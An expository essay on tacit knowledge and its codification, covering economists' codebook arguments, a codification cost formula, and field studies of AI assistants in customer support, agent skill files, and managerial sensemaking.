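The case also gives little support for a general theory. Gourlay, who assessed the evidence for all four conversions, notes that Nonaka used this story to illustrate how people pass on practical skills, as opposed to mental models of the world. Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that Nonaka later revised the theory and described tacit and explicit knowledge as a continuum. Polanyi would still have disagreed, since he thought even the most explicit statement depends on tacit understanding.

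### The economists' codebook

Some economists suspected that scholars were calling knowledge tacit too readily. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the subject in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*. Their central idea is the codebook, a kind of authorized dictionary that people need to write and interpret codified knowledge. It might be an actual book, such as a cardiology textbook, or a set of standards that a group has agreed on.

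They distinguish knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that people could articulate but have not, and knowledge that nobody could articulate. They set aside the third kind as "not very interesting". Bartholomaei (2005) gives a reason for this in *To Know is to Be*. Nobody can choose whether to codify knowledge that cannot be codified, so an economist has little to say about it.

Cowan and colleagues argue that people could articulate much so-called tacit knowledge but have not done so. In some cases practitioners have a codebook but rarely consult it, which Cowan and colleagues call a displaced codebook. For example, a group of researchers may know their textbooks so well that they refer to them only when they disagree or someone's memory fails. A visitor who sees them coordinate with few words may conclude that they share tacit knowledge. Cowan and colleagues think many studies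 that stress tacit knowledge have made this mistake. Their explanation fits Collins's TEA laser poorly, at least for the electrical lead, because nobody had written down its length.

In other cases no codebook exists because nobody has needed one. People who agree about what they are doing and why can carry on without writing it down, and Kimble reports that Cowan and colleagues consider this common in large organizations. A dispute creates a demand for written rules, which someone with enough authority may then issue. If nobody has that authority, the group may follow a guru instead. On this account, a ward may have no written rule about when to wake a doctor simply because nobody there has argued about it.

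New technology can also make it possible to codify knowledge that could not be codified before. People cannot say how they recognise a face, but Bartholomaei points out that the police can get a likeness by asking a witness to pick the closest match from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. Machine learning may be another way to codify knowledge, since it finds patterns in examples without anyone having to state them.

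Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, object that Cowan and colleagues fail to separate knowledge about the world (know-what) from skills (know-how). This criticism seems fair, because it is much easier to see how a codebook could hold a solvent's boiling point than the skill of distilling it. Johnson and colleagues add that most useful knowledge mixes tacit and codified elements, and that it loses some of its character when people codify it. They also accuse Cowan and colleagues of assuming that codification is always progress. That charge is less fair, because Cowan and colleagues acknowledge that too much codification can lock an organization into obsolete ways of thinking.

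Nightingale (2003), in *If Nelson and Winter are only half right about tacit knowledge*, criticizes the division between tacit and codified knowledge. He bases his account of tacit knowledge on biological explanations of how brain processes produce mental states and speech, and on the work of the philosopher John Searle. Searle held that people can understand a sentence only against a background of abilities that are not themselves sentences. If that is right, codified knowledge still depends on tacit knowledge, as Polanyi also argued.

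Paul Duguid, another critic, raises a problem much like Ryle's regress. Either a codebook explains itself, which is circular, or another codebook has to explain it, and so on. In answer, Cowan and colleagues accept that reading a code may take specialised knowledge that is itself tacit, and that what is codified for one person may be incomprehensible to another. This avoids the regress but weakens their position somewhat, because a codebook is then useful only while there are people who can read it, and an organization may lose those people when its practitioners leave.

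The economists' claim may also become impossible to test. If a skill remains unwritten after years of effort, they can always say that writing it down would have cost too much. Practice theorists can protect their own claim in a similar way, by saying that any successful manual left something out.

### When codifying pays

Cowan and colleagues say that whether people codify knowledge depends on the costs and benefits they perceive. A simple version of the condition, which ignores interest rates, is that an organization should codify a skill if

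T × (n × b − m) + p × s × L > F

where

- F is the one-off cost of producing the record, including any new vocabulary it needs
- m is the yearly cost of keeping the record up to date
- T is the number of years the record stays useful
- n is the number of newcomers a year who learn from it
- b is the saving in training costs for each newcomer
- p is the chance that the experienced staff leave during those years
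- L is the cost of rebuilding the skill from nothing if they do
- s is the share of that rebuilding cost that the record would save.

Suppose a neonatal unit is considering a guide to the early signs of bowel disease, like the one Militello drew from her interviews. In this invented example, the guide costs $60,000 to produce and $5,000 a year to maintain, and it stays useful for five years. The unit takes on four new nurses a year, and the guide saves $3,000 in supervision for each. Leaving aside the chance that the experienced nurses leave, the benefit after maintenance is 5 × ($12,000 − $5,000), or $35,000. That is less than the $60,000 production cost, so the unit should not write the guide. An observer might describe what the nurses know as tacit, although the only obstacle to writing it down is the cost.

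If three similar units share the guide at no extra cost, it serves twelve newcomers a year and the benefit rises to $155,000. Writing the guide is now clearly worthwhile, even though the nurses' knowledge hasn't changed.

The chance of losing the experienced staff matters most when the decision is close. Suppose the single unit faces a 10 per cent chance that its experienced nurses leave within the five years, and that rebuilding their skill from nothing would cost $400,000. If the guide would save a share s of that cost, its total benefit is $35,000 plus $40,000 × s, which exceeds its $60,000 cost only if s is above 0.625. An economist who expects the guide to save 80 per cent of the rebuilding cost would write it, because the benefit is $67,000, while a practice theorist who expects it to save 20 per cent would not, because the benefit is only $43,000. Both can accept the formula, but they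 disagree about how much of a lost skill a document can restore.

The other quantities are also hard to estimate. The first record in a field can be very expensive because people must first agree on terms. Maintenance costs depend on how stable the subject is. Kimble cites the economists Patrick Cohendet and Edward Steinmueller, who expect increasing returns from codifying a stable physical process but not from codifying skills that depend on constantly shifting social interaction. The condition also leaves out the risk that competitors will copy what a firm writes down.

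Organizations may also record the wrong things. Kimble recounts that Xerox, in its early knowledge management efforts, recorded how it thought its work should be done and ignored knowledge from actual practice, which later turned out to be vital. Such a record would have a low s even if a better one was possible.

### If the people leave and the records stay

Suppose all of a firm's practitioners leave at once but every record survives. If the representational view is right, capable newcomers should recover the lost ability, at a speed that depends mainly on how good the records are. When they get stuck, somebody should be able to identify the missing instruction and add it to the manual, so that the next group does not get stuck at the same point. Help from a retired practitioner would mostly save them time.

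Practice theorists would expect the newcomers, even with excellent records, to cope with routine work but struggle with cases that call for judgement. They would expect more records to soon stop helping, but a few weeks beside a retired practitioner to help a great deal. Without such a person, the newcomers would have to improve by trial and error, and might develop a practice that worked but differed from the old one. For example, a flute workshop that restarted from drawings might make good flutes that feel different.

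Several of these writers would predict something in between. Cowan and colleagues could expect a fast recovery if the veterans had only stopped consulting a codebook and the newcomers had enough training to read it. Johnson and colleagues would presumably expect know-what to return sooner than know-how. No prediction follows from intellectualism, because Stanley and Williamson can say that the newcomers know the right facts but do not yet grasp them practically.

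An experiment could give the same records to two similar groups of newcomers and let only one group work with a former practitioner. If that group did better, the result would be ambiguous, because the practitioner might only have mentioned things that somebody forgot to write down. The researchers would therefore need to record everything the practitioner told the group and give the transcript to a third group. If the third group caught up, that would favour the representational view. If it stayed behind after the same amount of practice, the practitioner must have helped in a way that the transcript did not convey.

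## Can an AI model hold or pass on tacit knowledge?

A firm that loses its practitioners may now have an AI model trained on records of their work, as well as the documents they left. The model might do their tasks, hold their knowledge in some sense, or teach it to newcomers, but being able to do one of these does not imply being able to do the others. For example, a pocket calculator does long division without teaching anyone the method, while a book of piano exercises only helps people learn to play.

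Economists long assumed that a machine could not do a task unless someone could explain how to do it, because a programmer had to write down every step. The economist David Autor named this obstacle Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). People can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl or write a persuasive paragraph, but they cannot state the rules they follow. The paradox helps explain why computers took over bookkeeping and data entry long before they could write a tactful email.

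In the 1980s, AI researchers interviewed experts and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of "if…then" rules for tasks such as diagnosing diseases and recommending loans (Brynjolfsson and Li, *The Economics of Generative AI*, 2024). These expert systems had limited commercial success, roughly as the Dreyfus brothers expected of programs made from experts' stated rules.

Autor described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings until a few rules are enough, much as the flour industry does for the bread machine, or they can have the machine infer what to do from examples.

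### Learning from examples

In machine learning, developers supply examples of a task and a procedure for fitting a model to them. Suppose a firm has logs of chats in which its support staff helped customers. Let x be a conversation up to some point and y the reply that the employee wrote next. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable quantities, together called θ, and it gives a probability to every possible reply. Training searches for the θ that makes this total as small as possible:

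L(θ) = − Σ wᵢ × log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the employee's actual reply in example i, and wᵢ is the weight the developers attach to that example. If the weight is 1, a reply with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The procedure changes θ in many small steps, each of which tends to make the recorded replies a little more probable.

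Developers fit the model to what experts did, not to what they said about it. The formula therefore doesn't include the experts' reasons, and developers can fit it whether or not the experts could have explained their decisions.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) uses data from 5,172 customer-support agents to study an assistant of this kind. According to the paper, the best agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes time at first but avoids solving the wrong problem. An agent might never think to mention this habit in an interview, but if it shows up in the logs, training on them will still make the assistant more likely to suggest early questions.

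The assistant's developers started from GPT-3, an early LLM. They trained it further on support chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. In another round of training, they favoured replies that expressed empathy or pointed to suitable documentation. Some of the assistant's suggestions are banal, such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which it offers because such phrases tend to go with good outcomes.

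### What the examples leave out

A model can learn only from what its training records contain. If a nurse calls a doctor because a patient looks grey, the hospital's records will include the call but often not the greyness. The model might find something in the records that usually accompanies greyness, such as extra readings the nurse took. Otherwise, the call will look random. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that documents, task logs and performance figures often miss such weak signals. Yuan proposes that developers collect experts' hunches over long periods and check with the experts whether the system has interpreted them properly, but the paper describes future systems and does not test one.

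*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) points out that any finite set of observations, however good, is consistent with many accounts of a professional's method. Suppose every patient for whom a nurse raised the alarm was both grey and quiet, and no other patient was either. The rules "call if grey" and "call if quiet" fit these records equally well but give different answers for a patient who is grey and chatty. More examples help only if they include unusual patients like this one, and those are the patients for whom an organization most needs judgement.

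What developers treat as the expert's answer also matters. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed managers at a major US hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools. Each tool had scored well against "ground truth", the labels from qualified experts that developers treat as correct. When the managers tried the tools in practice, none met their expectations.

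When the managers looked for the reason, they began to see how uncertain the labels were. A label records an expert's conclusion, which is know-what. In practice, experts handle uncertain conclusions with know-how that the tools lacked. A doctor who is unsure about a scan might compare it with an older one or ask a colleague about the patient's symptoms, but a tool trained only on scans and labels does neither. The accuracy scores could not reveal this problem because the developers had tested the tools against the same kind of label they had trained them on. If experts tend to misread a certain shadow, a tool that misreads it in the same way is scored as correct.

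Lebovitz and her colleagues studied only five tools at one hospital, and the fault they found comes partly from what the developers chose to record. A label records only the conclusion of a diagnosis, while a support chat contains much of the work, including which questions the agent asked and in what order. Some know-how can therefore get into a model if it leaves traces in the record.

### The customer-support study

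Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small American businesses. A chat averages about 40 minutes, and the agent spends most of that time finding out what is wrong. The AI assistant shows the agent suggested replies and links to the firm's technical documents, which the agent can use, edit or ignore.

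The firm introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Each agent needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget was limited, so members of the same team started at different times. The economists could therefore compare the change in performance among agents who received the assistant with the change among those who did not yet have it. Their data cover 3 million chats, including 1.2 million by the 1,636 agents who had received the assistant. Managers decided who started when and might have favoured stronger agents, but the gain did not shrink when the economists used the date on which an agent's team first got the assistant instead of the agent's own date.

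Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, from about two. Agents finished chats sooner and handled more of them at once, while customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

The gains went mainly to weaker and newer agents. Agents whose earlier performance was in the lowest fifth solved 36 per cent more problems per hour. Those in the highest fifth had no significant change in problems solved per hour, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents with less than a month in the job gained the most, and those with more than a year gained nothing. Agents with two months in the job who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it.

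One would expect this pattern if the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else, since the best agents already had them. The agents' messages give some support to that explanation. Among agents with the assistant, the similarity between low-skilled and high-skilled agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The economists call this evidence only suggestive, because a change in what customers asked about could also have altered the messages.

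Part of the gain may have come from codified knowledge. The links lead to technical documents, and the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems, where an agent would otherwise have had to search for an answer. The study does not separate the effect of the links from the effect of the suggested replies.

A later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which support agents could use an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker agents gained the most, while the top fifth received lower customer ratings and saw more customers return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents handled several chats at once, because when these agents used it, they spent longer away from each chat and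 replied more slowly. Blind trust is an unlikely explanation, since top agents used the assistant less often than others did and were less likely to follow its suggestions.

On average, the Alibaba assistant made chats faster and raised customer ratings, but it had no significant effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days. It may have improved how agents dealt with customers more than how well they solved problems.

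At the software firm, technical failures occasionally stopped the assistant for anything from a few minutes to a few hours, once because an engineer's load test had crashed it. To test whether the agents had learned anything, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the length of chats during these outages with the length of chats before the agents had the assistant.

Chats during outages were roughly 15 to 25 per cent shorter than before agents got the assistant. Agents were hardly any faster if the outage came a month after they got it, but clearly faster if it came after three months. Those who followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start became faster without it, while those who often ignored the suggestions showed no improvement during outages even after long access.

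These results suggest that some agents learned from the assistant rather than merely coming to depend on it, at least during the study. However, the evidence is fairly weak. Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The improvement during outages was also larger than the 10 to 15 per cent that the economists found when the assistant was working, which suggests that chance or an easier mix of chats explains some of it. The economists had no data on whether agents solved the problem in each of these chats, and a short chat may have left it unsolved. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them more closely may simply have been keener to learn. Trials with students and programmers, in which researchers decide who gets AI, test learning more directly.

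The best agents followed the assistant's suggestions more over time, even though the quality of their chats fell slightly. Their chats help train later versions of the assistant, so those versions may have fewer original solutions to learn from. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse during the study.

### Does the model hold the knowledge?

Faraj and colleagues argue that neither the representational nor the practice-based view can account for LLMs, because both assume that only people produce knowledge and that technology stores or carries it. The representational view fits a database, which returns what somebody put into it, but an LLM composes a new answer each time, so storing, retrieving and inferring are no longer separate steps. The practice-based view ties knowing to bodies and shared activity, but an LLM can produce a plausible diagnosis without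 a body or any experience of a ward. Faraj and colleagues call LLMs monsters, a term from the philosopher Donna Haraway for things that cross the boundaries people use to classify the world.

Their account centres on analogy, which they see as a basic way in which people extend what they know to unfamiliar situations. For example, someone who compares an airport to a water distribution network can see that check-in desks limit the flow of passengers as narrow pipes limit the flow of water. According to Faraj and colleagues, people draw such comparisons from experience and an understanding of causes, while LLMs draw them from statistical association. An LLM represents words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that depend on which words occur together in text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors, and a relation between two words becomes a difference between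 their vectors. The standard example is

vector(king) − vector(man) + vector(woman) ≈ vector(queen)

When words are represented as vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". When asked to explain an analogy, an LLM produces what looks like a causal argument, but Faraj and colleagues say this hides the statistical operations behind the result. They see the greatest promise and the greatest risk in analogies that claim a deep similarity between distant fields, such as immunology and computer security. People often cannot judge whether such an analogy is an insight or "seductive nonsense".

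Two of the three challenges they describe for organizations concern inquiry and agency. In inquiry, people can now draw on far more fields than any one expert could master, but the answers may sound plausible without being true. Organizations therefore need dialogical vetting, in which people repeatedly question an output and check it against what they know of the situation. Agency becomes a problem when a manager acts on an LLM's analysis, because it is unclear who can be said to have known the answer and who is responsible if it was wrong.

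The point about vetting matters most for tacit knowledge, because often only someone with a feel for the work can tell that a fluent answer does not suit a particular patient or customer. Faraj and colleagues worry that reliance on LLMs will erode that feel. If they are right, organizations would become worse at checking answers while having more of them to check. But their paper is theoretical and does not measure whether this is happening.

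The claim that LLMs fit neither view is less convincing. A supporter of the representational view can answer that a model's parameters are stored content, which a firm can copy and move even though nobody can read it. A practice theorist can answer that the training texts came from people who took part in the practice and that knowing happens when staff use the output.

The vector example also has limited relevance to LLMs, because it comes from older systems that gave each word a single fixed vector, whereas an LLM adjusts its vectors to the surrounding text. Developers also train LLMs on people's ratings and on whether answers to problems are correct, so word association is only part of the training. Describing an answer as the result of statistics does not settle whether the system knows anything, any more than describing nerve cells settles whether a person does.

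Whether a model holds tacit knowledge depends largely on what "hold" means. Someone who, like Ryle, looks for know-how in performance could say that a model has some if it handles new and varied cases well. Polanyi would disagree, because for him tacit knowledge involves a person's awareness of clues. Collins's collective knowledge raises a more practical problem, which is that a group's standards can change after a model is trained. A model trained on last year's chats reflects what staff considered a polite reply last year, and it will not reflect their new standards unless someone updates it.

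A model's main advantage for an organization is that it keeps working after the experts leave, but its main drawback is that nobody can look inside it and read what they knew. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) gives the example of a support worker who replaces an assistant's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The firm logs the correction, turns it into a reference answer, uses it to train the assistant and later builds that training into a successor. Each step makes the correction harder to trace to the worker or remove. If she leaves, she keeps her skill but loses access to the assistant, while the firm keeps using what she taught it. If the successor later grants an exception wrongly, the firm cannot find and correct a faulty line as it could in a manual.

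### Instruction files for AI agents

Firms can also record expertise for AI in a form that people can read. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, can load a text file, often called a skill, that explains how to do a particular kind of work. Writing a skill is codification in the traditional sense, except that the text is written for an AI. An LLM already has wide general knowledge, including much of what Cowan and colleagues call the codebook, so the writer can leave out much that an expert system of the 1980s would have needed.

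In *SkillsBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, three combinations of model and software completed 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points more of the tasks with curated files than without them. When the agents wrote their own files first, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no file. The curated files evidently contained something useful that the models did not supply themselves.

Omissions from the files are harder to establish. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, 2026) used an automatic checker on real skill files and found that over 99 per cent broke at least one recommended writing practice, but a badly written file may still contain what matters. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) cites a more revealing study of 2,303 agent instruction files, in which only 14.5 per cent specified security and governance constraints. The writers of the other files may have taken such constraints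 for granted, as skilled people often do, or relied on other software to enforce them.

Bakal, who works at Yahoo, also surveyed 67 engineers there about a collection of 87 skill files. They estimated that the files saved them 2.6 hours a week on average, but this does not show how much of the senior engineers' judgement the files contained.

According to *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), routine work records often omit which cues matter, why a judgement is reasonable and when a familiar approach stops working. The paper describes a platform that adds interviews to these records and sorts the results into rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, unusual cases and skills. Using material from 20 practitioners, the platform turned 1,576 files into 23,024 records of individual experience. The number of records does not show whether an agent that uses them would judge a new case as the practitioners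 would.

People also hold back knowledge they could put into words. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 American workers, over 80 per cent of whom reported expertise beyond their firm's documents in areas such as client interaction and project management. Workers who watched a video explaining that employers can use records of employees' work to train AI were less willing to document what they do than workers who watched a similar video without that information. Collins would call much of what workers held back relational knowledge.

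Song, Zhu and colleagues (*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, 2026) had 61 professionals work through a difficult case from their own occupation. In one case, an employee complained about a manager but did not want the complaint on file. The participants wrote down what they would do and why, and discussed it with two simulated colleagues. An LLM drafted a skill file from this material, and the participants corrected it. Of those asked whether AI systems could reuse their material, 77 per cent agreed, compared with 97 per cent of those asked about human professionals.

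Among the participants who agreed to let AI reuse their material, 87 per cent released their written reasoning but only 65 per cent released their conversations, though the difference could be due to chance. Some thought conversations were too private or too easy to misread out of context. One participant thought the file would be good enough for simple conversations but not for "anything that requires interpreting nuance". Because an LLM wrote the drafts and participants generally changed little, the study is better evidence of what people will release than of what they can put into words.

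Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tested recall and judgement separately, using files that software from Kassis's company had compiled from the public work of four experts. An agent with these files answered all 20 questions about obscure statements by the experts, while agents working from memory answered at most 10. This is unsurprising because the questions came from the same material as the files. A simple keyword search of that material also led to 15 to 17 correct answers.

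The tests of judgement were inconclusive because they were too easy. With or without a file, agents found 94 to 97 per cent of the faults that Kassis had planted in engineering tasks, and in 16 new scenarios they nearly always made the choice that the experts' principles implied.

For a better test, Kassis suggests interviewing or shadowing an expert, writing the file, and then giving the expert and the agent later cases that the file does not cover. Researchers could compare what each decides, which cues each picks up and when each stops. If the agent failed where the expert succeeded, something would be missing. If the expert could then name the missing instruction and the agent succeeded with it, the expert had merely left it out. If repeated corrections did not help, the expert might be unable to state the missing part, or the agent might be unable to perceive it.

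An instruction file written for an agent could also teach a newcomer, who can read it too. But a newcomer has little reason to study the file while the agent is doing the work, and because it was written for an LLM, it may leave out basics that a newcomer still has to learn.

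## What happens to an organization's sensemaking when AI supplies the interpretation?

When a customer's behaviour puzzles an employee, she can now ask an AI model to explain it and get a plausible answer within seconds. Some organizational scholars worry that this can keep her from learning. They argue that people learn when something does not fit their expectations and they have to work out why. A fluent answer can resolve the mismatch before they have done that work, or even noticed anything odd. Even if the answer is correct and helps the employee serve the customer better, her own ability to read customers may stop growing.

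Research on this mechanism is mostly theoretical so far, and the main field case involves a different kind of loss.

### Dewey's account of inquiry

In *How We Think* (1910), the American philosopher John Dewey divided reflection into five steps. A person feels a difficulty, works out where it lies, thinks of a possible solution, reasons about what that solution would imply, and then observes or experiments to decide whether to accept it.

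Suppose an account manager at a telecoms company has a business customer who has gone quiet. AI could help at every step.

| Dewey's step | What the account manager does | What AI could do instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Felt difficulty | Notices that the customer no longer phones | Summarise the account, so that she no longer looks at it herself |
| Locating the difficulty | Realises that the calls stopped when a new finance director arrived | Search the records for what changed |
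| Suggested solution | Guesses that the director wants lower prices | Offer this explanation and several others |
| Reasoning | Expects that the director is asking rivals for quotes | Work out what each explanation implies |
| Observation and experiment | Takes the director to lunch and asks | Write to the director and analyse the reply |

The first step, feeling a difficulty, is easy to miss. If the AI summary describes the account as stable because the monthly bill has not changed, the account manager never feels one. If she does feel one and asks an AI model about it, the first explanation may sound so reasonable that she accepts it without looking further. In a passage quoted by the literary blog Brain Pickings (2014), Dewey called accepting a suggestion at once "uncritical thinking."

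The customer will still stay or leave regardless of the AI model's interpretation, but the account manager may learn less from the outcome. If she guessed that the finance director wanted lower prices and then finds that he wanted faster repairs, she has a reason to change how she thinks about finance directors. If the guess came from an AI model, she may conclude only that the model was wrong this time.

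A helpful senior colleague can also explain a problem before a junior has thought about it, so this effect is not unique to AI. But the colleague is often busy, may first ask what the junior thinks, and will remember the question. *Organizational Learning Lens* (2026), an essay on whether intelligent technology makes organizations more intelligent, argues that learning is becoming less tied to shared experience and to an organization's people and routines. For example, if juniors take their questions to an AI model, senior staff may not find out that several customers stopped communicating in the same month.

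In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum draw on Dewey to argue more strongly that what AI does at these steps differs in kind from human judgement. They call it reckoning, a term from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. A person exercising judgement asks which facts matter, imagines what each course of action would be like, and weighs values along the way. Reckoning treats the data as correct and the goals as settled.

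Moser and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic as their example. Some governments kept questioning the data in their models and weighing the social and economic harm of restrictions. Others let figures such as the virus's reproduction number and hospital capacity determine their measures. Moser and colleagues fear that reckoning will replace judgement if people come to see the two as the same.

This contrast fits a fixed scoring formula better than it fits an LLM, which can question a user's figures or raise a consideration the user has ignored. But an LLM can use only the information it has access to. If the account manager has a vague sense that the finance director was being polite rather than friendly, and doesn't mention it, the model will answer without it. She may then drop the hunch because the model's explanation sounds complete.

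### Varone, Bolici and Crowston on verification

Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026), in *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, develop this worry into a model of how people work with AI. The model is a cycle with four phases:

- **Framing:** the user decides on the goal, the constraints and what would count as success.
- **Prompting:** the user delegates the task to the AI.
- **Interpreting:** the user works out what the output means in this situation and whether it fits what she already knows.
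- **Verifying:** the user checks the output and builds it into her work.

How a user frames a question determines how they judge everything that follows. Brain Pickings also quotes Dewey's example of a traveller, who tests suggestions differently if he wants the most beautiful path than if he wants to reach a particular city. Similarly, an account manager who asks how to keep a customer will look for different things in the answer than one who asks whether the customer is worth keeping.

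Varone and colleagues think prompting matters less than people assume. They read the research as showing that experienced users write shorter prompts because they know the subject well enough to judge and adapt the AI's output, while less experienced users write long prompts that do not improve the results.

Varone and colleagues' central claim is that a user's skill grows or shrinks depending on whether she verifies the AI's output. Asking why the AI chose a solution, or what it left out, makes her think about the problem again and may change how she understands it. If she only glances at the output and passes it on, she can perform well without learning much about the task, which they call "doing without learning".

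They also say that willingness and ability to verify predict learning much better than prompting skill does. However, the three studies they cite are about how to reduce overreliance on AI advice, how a model's accuracy affects people's trust in it, and why non-experts struggle to write prompts. None of them followed people long enough to see whether their expertise grew.

The paper is conceptual, and its only new data come from 16 preliminary interviews with university faculty and students who use AI to develop research software. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned the importance of verification unprompted, but they did not always practise it. One looked into the code only when the results didn't "pass a sniff test". Another cared little about understanding the details when tidying up survey data. The interviews show that these people think about checking, but cannot show whether those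 who check more learn more.

The sniff test also poses a problem for the model, because someone who can tell that a result seems wrong already has tacit knowledge of what results should look like, probably from years of producing them without AI. If verification builds skill but also requires it, people who start with some skill may gain more, while those who start with none have no way to begin building it.

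Varone and colleagues offer three propositions for other researchers to test. The first is that people who actively verify AI output are more likely to develop and keep expertise in the task than people who verify superficially or not at all. Comparing the two groups would not settle this, because capable and curious people probably verify more anyway. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to verify AI output or not, and later test everyone without AI.

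They would also need a measure of active verification that does not assume learning. If checking counts as active only when it makes someone rethink the problem, the proposition is almost true by definition. Varone and colleagues accept that researchers still have to work out how to measure the intention to verify.

The outages in the customer-support study are the closest thing to a test so far. The agents who became faster without the assistant were those who had followed it closely, which seems to conflict with the idea that deferring to AI prevents learning. But these agents may have checked the suggestions before following them, and the data do not show who did.

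The second proposition is that verification varies with expertise, and that people of intermediate skill have the most to gain or lose from it. Novices may try to check an answer and still miss what is wrong with it. Experts can check quickly and stay in control of the interpretation. People of intermediate skill can often sense that an answer is wrong but cannot yet say why. They may learn quickly if they pursue that feeling, or stop improving if they defer to the AI. This is the most useful of the three propositions because it is specific enough to be disproved, which would happen if novices varied more than intermediates.

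In their third proposition, Varone and colleagues expect people to verify more, and to keep more skill, where the organization rewards accuracy, gives feedback and builds checking into the work. They expect the opposite where it rewards speed, especially among novices who are afraid of looking incompetent. However, a compulsory check could become a formality, which would be superficial verification by the paper's own standard.

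As AI models become more accurate, checking their answers provides fewer surprises to learn from, and the time spent checking becomes harder to justify. Suppose an employee checks ten answers a day and catches every error. She finds two errors a day if one answer in five is wrong, but only one every two working weeks if one in a hundred is wrong. She could still learn by asking why a correct answer is correct, but nothing in the work would prompt her to do so.

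### Managers' practical wisdom

Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian, Mehreen Ashraf and Patrick Haack apply a similar idea to managers in *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*. Phronesis is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which includes seeing what is right to do in a particular case. Managers develop it through experience, reflection and dealing with other people, according to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026).

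Lindebaum and his co-authors describe "epistemic de-skilling," in which people gradually lose knowledge-related abilities because they hand too much of their thinking to generative AI. They expect it mainly when managers are under intense time pressure and use AI as a shortcut. For example, a manager with an hour to deal with an employee who keeps missing deadlines might ask an AI model what to do and receive a sensible plan for formal warnings. If she follows it without talking to him or his colleagues, she may never find out that he is caring for a sick parent. She also misses a chance to learn how such problems tend to look from the outside.

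The opposite process is epistemic up-skilling, in which a manager uses AI to challenge her assumptions and test her reasoning. Lindebaum and his co-authors expect this to take persistent effort, and think it is most likely when managers know they will have to account for their decisions. AI systems often cannot explain their answers well, so a manager who must justify a warning to an appeals panel has to supply the reasons herself. She may then discover that she has none, or that a conversation would have been better than a warning.

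This too is theory, and parts of it are open to doubt. A manager can use the gaps in an AI model's explanation only if she notices them, and LLMs produce fluent reasons even when the reasons are bad. Accountability could also have the opposite effect, because a manager who expects criticism may find it safer to say that she followed the system's advice. Many managers are both accountable and short of time. Whether they think harder or take the shortcut probably depends on how closely anyone examines their reasons.

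When AI supplies fluent reasons, colleagues also find it harder to judge what a manager knows. *The Appearance of Knowing* (2026), an essay on organization theory, argues that generative AI makes the appearance of knowledge easier to produce, meaning plausible claims that circulate as if someone had good grounds for them. It rejects the common claim that AI makes thinking itself nearly effortless. The distinction matters for sensemaking as Weick described it, because people under pressure act on an account when it is plausible. Producing a plausible account of a customer's troubles used to take some familiarity with the customer, so its plausibility was weak evidence that the speaker knew something. With AI, someone who has never met the customer can produce one just as easily.

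### The telecoms sales department

The main field case predates today's LLMs and concerns a predictive model. In *Make way for the algorithms*, Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021) report the surprising finding that employees who avoided using a technology helped bring about its full adoption.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020) describes the two-year study in the sales department of a large telecoms company. The company's 100 account managers sold to other businesses. For years they had got to know their customers personally, over frequent lunches and at sporting events, and had even kept track of the customers' family lives. A good account manager might therefore know that a customer was about to open a second office before any order reached the company's database.

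The company then brought in data scientists, who used large sets of historical data to predict customers' needs and sales opportunities. The data scientists were unfamiliar with how selling worked. The account managers did not want to work this way, but they didn't openly refuse. They said they were using the model and largely carried on as before, which Pachidi and colleagues call symbolic conformity.

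People often do this when a new system arrives, because they have no time to question it or do not want to seem like bad colleagues. It usually looks like a safe way to keep doing the job as they think best. Here, however, the data scientists concealed how little the account managers used the model and told management that the new approach was a great success. Pachidi and colleagues call this symbolic advocacy.

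The two pretences supported each other. The account managers claimed to use the model, which let the data scientists present it as successful, and its apparent success gave the account managers more reason to keep pretending. Management adopted the model fully and eventually made the account managers redundant.

Management may also have misread the sales figures. If the account managers were still selling through their personal contacts while claiming to follow the model, management would have credited the model with sales that those contacts produced. Organizational theorists call this superstitious learning, in which people misjudge what an action caused. Honest records of who used the model for which sales would have reduced the risk.

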